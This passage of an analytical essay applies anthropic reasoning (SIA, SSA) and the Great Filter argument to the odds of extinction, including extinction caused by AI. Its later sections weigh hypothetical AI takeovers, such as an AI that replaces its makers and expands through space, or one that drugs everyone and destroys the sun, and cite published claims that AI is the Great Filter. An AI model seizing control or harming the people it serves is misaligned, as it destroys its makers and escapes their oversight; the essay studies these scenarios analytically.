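A low q need not mean extinction, but Olson and Ord show that SIA still favours a low chance of survival. Suppose q is the product of several independent chances, such as the chance of surviving and the chance that a survivor expands. For each chance, SIA divides the prior probability of each possible value by that value, then renormalises. If each chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1 before the update, the chance of survival afterwards has a 90% probability of being 0.1, and so does the chance that a survivor expands. The same reasoning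 applies to any obstacle that all civilisations at our stage face.

### The model's own presumptuous philosopher

The effect on speed is even stronger. Olson and Ord imagine someone who hears two equally convincing lectures, one implying that the maximum practical speed is about 0.1 of light speed and the other that it is about 0.9. SIA favours the slower speed by (0.9/0.1)³, or 729 to 1, so this person should be 99.9% sure of it. Like Bostrom's philosopher, they would be answering a question about physics and engineering by counting observers.

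Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, acknowledged that the model could produce a presumptuous philosopher. SIA narrows the appearance rate of expanding civilisations to a range of about three orders of magnitude, however many the prior covers. Olson calls SIA the weakest link in the argument.

That paper also predicts how many expanding civilisations we should see. If they are easy to see, the probability that at least one is visible is 1 − v³, and the expected number visible is 1/v³ − 1. At half the speed of light (v = 0.5), we should expect to see about seven, with an 87.5% chance of seeing at least one. At a tenth of the speed of light, we should expect to see about a thousand. The person who left the lectures convinced that travel is slow should therefore be very surprised to see none.

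A search that finds nothing can therefore undo the update on speed. The expected number of visible civilisations is γq(1 − v³)s, so the probability that a perfect survey finds none is exp(−γq(1 − v³)s). Multiplying this by the fraction of space that is still empty gives exp(−γqs), which does not depend on v, so the person's credence in the slower speed returns to 50%.

The same calculation does not change the update on q. The number of visible civilisations depends on γ and q only through their product, just as the empty sky in Grace's argument constrains only pq.

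For an imperfect survey, v³ becomes v³ + c(1 − v³), where c is the fraction of visible civilisations that the survey would detect. If c is only 0.1, the 99.9% confidence in the slower speed falls to about 88%. If c is 0.01, it is still about 98.5%. Olson and Ord leave open what value of c current astronomy justifies. The G-HAT survey looked for waste heat from about 100,000 galaxies and, as Cook reports, found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. But the observable universe has vastly more galaxies, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expanding civilisations are highly visible.

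Olson and Ord answer the charge of presumption by saying that SIA has made a testable prediction. If the prediction is correct, projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims to send probes to other stars at 0.2 of light speed, should meet unforeseen difficulties. If much higher speeds come to look practical, either SIA or the cosmology is wrong, and the pessimism about human survival is discredited too.

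The test can provide evidence about SIA, but weaker evidence than it seems to. Suppose engineers showed that civilisations could expand at 0.9 of light speed. Someone who rejected SIA and trusted both lectures equally would have given this a 50% chance, and a follower of SIA about 0.14%, so the result would count against SIA by a factor of 365. If we allow for a survey that would have caught one expanding civilisation in ten, the factor is only about four. If Starshot failed, that would be only weak evidence for SIA, because such an ambitious project could easily fail for ordinary reasons. Reaching 0.2 of light speed would not show that self-replicating craft can cross between galaxies.

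A follower of SIA could also blame the model. The formulas treat q and v separately, so learning that v is high doesn't change P(q)/q. Fast spacecraft would reduce the pessimism about q only for someone who took them as evidence against SIA or the rest of the model. Bostrom's philosopher keeps relying on SIA after losing the bet on T4, and makes another bet.

Only our own expansion would directly cancel the update on q. The probability that we succeed is q, and multiplying P(q)/q by q gives back P(q). In the earlier example, the 98% credence in q = 0.01 would return to 50%. Someone who had never used SIA would start at 50% and become 98% confident of the higher value. As Olson and Ord point out, we would get this evidence too late to help us decide how to reduce the risk.

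### How much depends on the anthropic rule?

Cook compared the rules using three priors, based on different views about the number of hard steps. Life is common under the optimistic prior and rare under the pessimistic one. The table gives the probability that we are alone in the observable universe, given that we see no grabby civilisations. For anthropic decision theory, the figures are the weight a person should give to being alone when making decisions.

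| Rule | Optimistic prior | Middle prior | Pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, civilisations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| Anthropic decision theory, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic decision theory, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

Under SIA, the choice between these priors makes almost no difference, which critics call presumptuous. The SSA figures vary more and, as Hanson's reply showed, also depend on which planets are habitable.

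In 2019, Lukas Finnveden used SIA to estimate how much of the universe other civilisations would take. The estimate starts from a prior on which life typically begins on only one planet in 10^100. After applying SIA and accounting for the fact that nobody has colonised our galaxy, Finnveden gets a median estimate that about four planets in 10^17 produce a civilisation that spreads between galaxies. On average, by the time we arrived, other civilisations would already hold 95% of the space we could reach.

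Both analyses exclude very small values of q. Cook assumes that at least one civilisation in a hundred expands, and Finnveden at least one in ten thousand. If q could be one in a trillion, weighting by P(q)/q would give that possibility enormous weight, and there might be no other expanding civilisations to meet. The confident prediction that space contains many expanding civilisations therefore depends on ruling out the hypotheses that Grace's argument favours most.

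Finnveden defends the exclusion on practical grounds, using anthropic decision theory. A person using this theory keeps their original probabilities but treats each choice as made by all their copies at once. A total utilitarian, who cares about the sum of welfare, gives a choice more weight in a universe with more copies, and so acts as though civilisations are common, much as a follower of SIA would. An average utilitarian, who cares about welfare per individual, does not give extra copies the same weight, and so acts more like a follower of SSA.

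The theory also changes what the update on q means for decisions about the distant future. Civilisations like ours are 50 times as numerous if q is 0.01 as if q is 0.5, but each is 50 times less likely to expand. If a choice matters only when the civilisation goes on to expand, the two effects cancel, and a total utilitarian should weight the two values of q by their original probabilities. The effect on speed also roughly cancels, because slower civilisations are more numerous but each takes less space. Olson and Ord's pessimism therefore loses most of its practical force for a total utilitarian. The presumption remains in Bostrom's original case, where a total utilitarian would still bet heavily on T2 because a trillion times as many people would gain if the bet won.

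### Models and rules from 2026

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) replaces hard steps, which critics challenged forcefully in 2025, with a simpler model of "infections" that spread between galaxies. Its three parameters are how often a galaxy starts an infection, how fast the infection spreads, and when infections first become possible. If infections spread at a tenth of light speed and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one start per million galaxies is enough to infect half the universe by now. If they spread at close to light speed, one per billion is enough.

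The chance that a galaxy remains uninfected again falls exponentially with the product of the starting rate and the cube of the speed. Olson and Ord's derivation would therefore apply almost unchanged, and doubts about hard steps do not weaken it.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, change the anthropic rule instead, partly because of the presumptuous philosopher. Under their rule, full indexical conditioning, you take into account both that someone with all your memories exists and that you are that person, out of everyone you might have been. A larger number of people makes the first more probable and the second less probable by the same factor, so the effects cancel. For example, someone who knows only that they were born in Wales should think it more likely than before that Wales has more people than the United States. If they began with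 no idea how the combined population was split between the two, the probability rises from one half to three quarters. They learn nothing directly about the size of the combined population.

This rule gives Bostrom's philosopher no reason to prefer T2, because the larger universe contains more people in every situation. It also blocks the step that produced P(q)/q, since it no longer favours a higher γ in itself. But the reference class can still support pessimism. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question, though they leave a formal treatment for later work. A class large enough for questions about expansion would presumably include the members of expanding civilisations. If those civilisations have enormous populations, our not belonging to one is evidence that few civilisations ever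 expand.

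## What the argument implies for extinction caused by AI

Extinction caused by AI could take two forms. In a sterile catastrophe, AI destroys the civilisation that built it and nothing expands afterwards, perhaps because the AI is destroyed too. In an expanding takeover, AI replaces its makers and spreads through space. An expanding takeover counts towards q just as a human colony would, so it can't explain why the sky looks empty.

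### Why an expanding AI is not a filter

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a forum post from 2012, develops this point from Hanson's remark that an unfriendly super-AI "should be visible". Unfriendly AI (UFAI) is AI whose goals are bad for its makers. If such AIs had destroyed many civilisations like ours, we should see them spreading, or they would have taken Earth before we could look. The more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less reason you have to think that expanding AI is the main danger, and vice versa.

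The argument doesn't show that AI is safe. The post allows that a planet might have one chance in 10^100 of producing intelligent life, which might then have only one chance in ten of surviving the development of AI. One commenter therefore wants the title to say only that UFAI (unfriendly AI) can't be the *only* great filter. Another answers that an AI takeover would be a disaster for us but not a filter, because something from Earth would still colonise the galaxy. They disagree mainly about what "filter" means, and the danger to humans is the same either way.

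Miller (2019), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, treats the Great Filter and unfriendly AI as perils of which at most one can be real, and concludes that convincing evidence for both could be better news than evidence for only one. This depends on how strongly evidence for each peril counts against the other. Suppose the two perils and safety from both start out equally likely, and evidence for each peril is ten times as likely under that peril as under safety. If the evidence is as likely under the other peril as under safety, adding evidence for the second peril lowers the chance of safety from 8% to 5%. But if it is a hundred times less likely under the other peril than under safety, the same addition raises the chance of safety from 9% to 83%.

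Several commenters look for ways AI could expand without our noticing. Probes at 99.9% of light speed would cross the galaxy only about a century behind their own light, so a young civilisation would almost never see them coming. The best reply is that colonisation would have prevented our observations whether or not the probes were visible beforehand. If such expansion were common, few new civilisations could arise this late in the universe's history. The commenter who raised the objection conceded that it was worrying that we arose so late.

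Others suggest that the AI might stop or hide. Both are possible, but they would explain the silence only if nearly every AI did one or the other. An AI told to keep everyone on Earth happy for as long as the sun lasts might drug everyone, destroy the sun and shut down. But an AI whose goal included a high probability of success could easily send out probes to make sure that nothing undid its work. An AI might also keep quiet in case there was an older, hidden rival, though collecting energy from stars produces heat that is hard to conceal.

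According to another comment, the case for a late filter depends on SIA, since an empty sky is no surprise if intelligent life is rare. For example, someone might give 60% to civilisations being rare, 10% to their being common but ending in sterile catastrophes, and 30% to their being common and followed by visible expansion, whether by the civilisations themselves or by AI. The empty sky rules out the last possibility, leaving 86% for rarity and 14% for sterile catastrophe. SIA then all but eliminates rarity, so sterile catastrophe gets nearly all the probability, and neither step favours an AI takeover followed by expansion.

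### Recent claims that AI is the Great Filter

Commenters in 2012 had trouble finding anyone who had seriously argued that AI explains why we see no aliens. Researchers have since done so in print. In 2023, Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University proposed AI as a likely candidate for the Great Filter, comparing humans facing a more intelligent competitor to the Neanderthals. But Al-Sibai, in *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying “Great Filter”*, reports that Bailey also warned against signalling to alien AIs, which might come to Earth for resources. An AI that travelled between stars for resources would be an expanding civilisation, and if such AIs were common, we would have to explain their absence too.

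The astronomer Michael Garrett argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that superintelligence usually arrives before a civilisation can settle other planets, and that technical civilisations therefore last only 100 to 200 years. Garrett assumes that other civilisations arise, and uses optimistic values in the Drake equation, which estimates how many are detectable at once. Those values give a number about 0.01 times their lifetime in years, so that lifetime implies one or two in the galaxy at any time, which fits the failure of radio searches to find any.

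The lack of expansion is much harder to explain in this way. Garrett acknowledges that a machine civilisation would be well suited to spreading through the galaxy, so the explanation works only if the machines usually perish too. A nuclear war started by automated weapons could destroy both the machines and their makers, but an engineered virus would kill only the makers. Garrett's figures imply a new civilisation every hundred years, or about 100 million over ten billion years. If even one in a million had led to expansion, there would have been about a hundred expansions. One might have been enough to fill the galaxy, since self-replicating machines could do so in about 650,000 years. Kipping still considers that figure viable, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026).

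Others give different reasons why the machines are missing. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, blames falling birth rates for extinction and suggests that machines never become conscious, remain tools, and stop working once their makers are gone. The suggestion about machines needs further argument, because a tool instructed to copy itself could expand without being conscious. Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that machines not shaped by natural selection need not be expansionist, an assumption that *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* disputes.

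Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, explains the absence of radio signals without assuming that civilisations destroy themselves. If technology improves a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming undetectable, and doubles in capability every five years, a civilisation is detectable for only about a century. Civilisations could then be "abundant and long-lived" but invisible to us. This explains the absence of signals better than the absence of colonisation, because a civilisation that had taken over Earth would have prevented us from existing, however advanced its transmitters were.

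In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev places the filter before AI can maintain and extend an industrial system in space with little help. After that, Ivliev argues, some expansion takes so few resources and is so useful that not every civilisation would refuse it. This counters a 2026 proposal by Sergey Popov that rational AI would see no reason to colonise the galaxy. On Ivliev's account, a sterile catastrophe is most plausible after AI can destroy its makers but before it can manage without them.

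That period might be short. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two, though the article calls for more thought about what such engineering requires. The shorter the period, the less likely that nearly every civilisation ends during it.

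None of these arguments has SIA as a premise, so the presumptuous philosopher objection doesn't undermine them. Garrett (2024) instead assumes that civilisations are common, a claim that SIA would support. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) make the same kind of assumption explicitly in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, which is not about AI. They calculate that if intelligent life is common, technological civilisations last at most about 5,000 years, and they present this as an upper limit, not a prediction. Someone who thinks that life rarely begins can accept the calculation and still reject a late filter.

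### What SIA does to each outcome

Olson and Ord's update on independent obstacles applies to sterile catastrophes if every civilisation at our stage faces them. Suppose you think the risk of such a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The update raises the average risk from 25.5% to about 34%.

The update does not apply if an AI takes over and then expands through space. If the AI expands as reliably and as fast as its makers would have, space fills up equally quickly either way, so SIA gives no reason to revise the chance of a takeover. If it expands more reliably or faster, SIA counts against takeovers, because they leave less room for observers like us. An AI that spread twice as fast as its makers would have would fill eight times the volume in the same time.

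An invented example shows that SIA can greatly lower the expected chance of expansion without changing the share of expansions that AI controls. In world A, 90% of civilisations lead to expansion, and in world B only 1% do. In both worlds, AI controls half of the expansions and its makers control the other half. You start with equal credence in A and B. SIA weights them by 1/0.9 and 1/0.01, a ratio of 90 to 1 in favour of B, so your credence in B rises to about 99%.

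| Outcome for a civilisation like ours | World A | World B | Before SIA | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers expand | 45% | 0.5% | 23% | 1% |
| AI replaces its makers and expands | 45% | 0.5% | 23% | 1% |
| Nothing expands | 10% | 99% | 55% | 98% |

The bottom row covers everything that prevents expansion, including nuclear war and a decision to stay at home. If AI causes a quarter of these failures in both worlds, SIA raises the chance of a sterile catastrophe from about 14% to 25%. But it lowers the total chance that AI ends the civilisation, with or without expansion, from about 36% to 25%. SIA can therefore make failure to expand almost certain while making extinction by AI less likely.

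These results assume that an expanding AI would have prevented us from arising or, on a simpler version of the argument, that we would see it. Only prevention affects the estimate of q, since a failed search leaves it unchanged. If AI instead expands quietly and leaves young planets alone, we can add a world C in which such an AI takes over 89.5% of civilisations, 0.5% expand with their makers still in control, and 10% do not expand. SIA gives B and C equal weight because they leave the same amount of room for new civilisations. With equal starting credence in all three worlds, the chance of an expanding takeover is 45% both before and after applying SIA.

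These arguments also assume that the risk is common to all civilisations. If Earth's prospects depend on its own governments, companies and early technical choices, the failure rate elsewhere is only weak evidence about them. In the extreme case, every civilisation draws its own odds of success independently from a known range. The number of observers in our position is then the same whatever odds Earth drew, so SIA doesn't change our estimate of those odds.

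The split between makers and AI must also be even in both worlds. Suppose instead that AI controls 80 of the 90 expansions per hundred civilisations in world A, while the makers control every expansion in world B. If something expands from Earth, the chance that AI is in control is 88% before applying SIA and 44% after. In the original example the chance stays at 50%, because SIA changes how often expansion happens without changing who controls it.

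### How evidence about AI on Earth enters

People who work on AI often express its danger as p(doom), which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, though there is no scientific way to determine the odds. An SIA calculation can start from such an estimate, but only after the person making it separates catastrophes that leave nothing to expand into space from takeovers by AI that does expand.

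Even then, how far SIA changes someone's p(doom) depends on more than the percentage they start with. Suppose two people each put the chance of a sterile catastrophe at 20% and, for simplicity, expect expansion otherwise. One is certain that one civilisation in five suffers this fate, so SIA leaves their p(doom) at 20%. The other gives 20% credence to the view that 999 civilisations in 1,000 suffer it, and 80% to the view that none do. SIA raises this person's credence in the deadlier view to 99.6%, and so their p(doom) to about 99.5%.

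Later discoveries would change these odds as any other evidence does. If engineers learned to keep advanced AI under control, and this was ten times as likely in world A as in world B, the odds on B would fall from 90:1 to 9:1. A discovery would have to be 90 times as likely in A to make the odds even. If the rate of expansion in B were one in a trillion instead of one in a hundred, no plausible research result could make them even, and a follower of SIA would be as hard to persuade as Bostrom's philosopher.

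### Is it still worth reducing the risk?

Hanson became more eager to build refuges after accepting Grace's argument. The opposite reaction is also reasonable. If nearly every civilisation fails, our efforts to survive will probably fail too, and we might do more good by helping people alive today. People often answer that we should act as if we live in a world where our actions matter. World B may be far more likely, but if nothing we do there makes much difference, we lose little by planning for world A.

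This answer depends on how a project reduces the risk. The table shows how many percentage points each of three invented projects adds to the chance of expansion in worlds A and B.

| Effect of the project | World A | World B | Average before SIA | Average after SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the existing chance of expansion by a tenth | 9 | 0.1 | 4.55 | 0.20 |
| Adds half a percentage point | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
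| Turns 1% of failures into expansions | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

SIA makes a project that raises the existing chance by a tenth about 23 times less valuable. World B is 90 times as likely as A, but the project achieves only one-ninetieth as much there, so the two factors cancel, as they do under anthropic decision theory. Someone choosing between projects of this kind can therefore treat the worlds as equally likely. But the project becomes much less attractive than helping people now, which does as much good in B as in A.

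A project that prevents a fixed share of failures is more valuable under SIA, because there are more failures to prevent. But it is less plausible that such a project would work if world B is real. Garrett recommends strict regulation of AI and faster progress towards settling other planets. Other civilisations have presumably thought of both, and if 99% of them failed anyway, the obvious precautions either don't work or are too hard to carry out. A precaution is more likely to succeed if few other civilisations could have tried it.

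By the same reasoning, work on giving AI acceptable goals still matters, even though SIA cuts the chance of an expanding takeover to 1% in the original example. SIA also cuts the chance that the AI's makers expand to 1%, so if anything does expand from Earth, it is still as likely to be an AI with goals of its own as a civilisation its makers would recognise.
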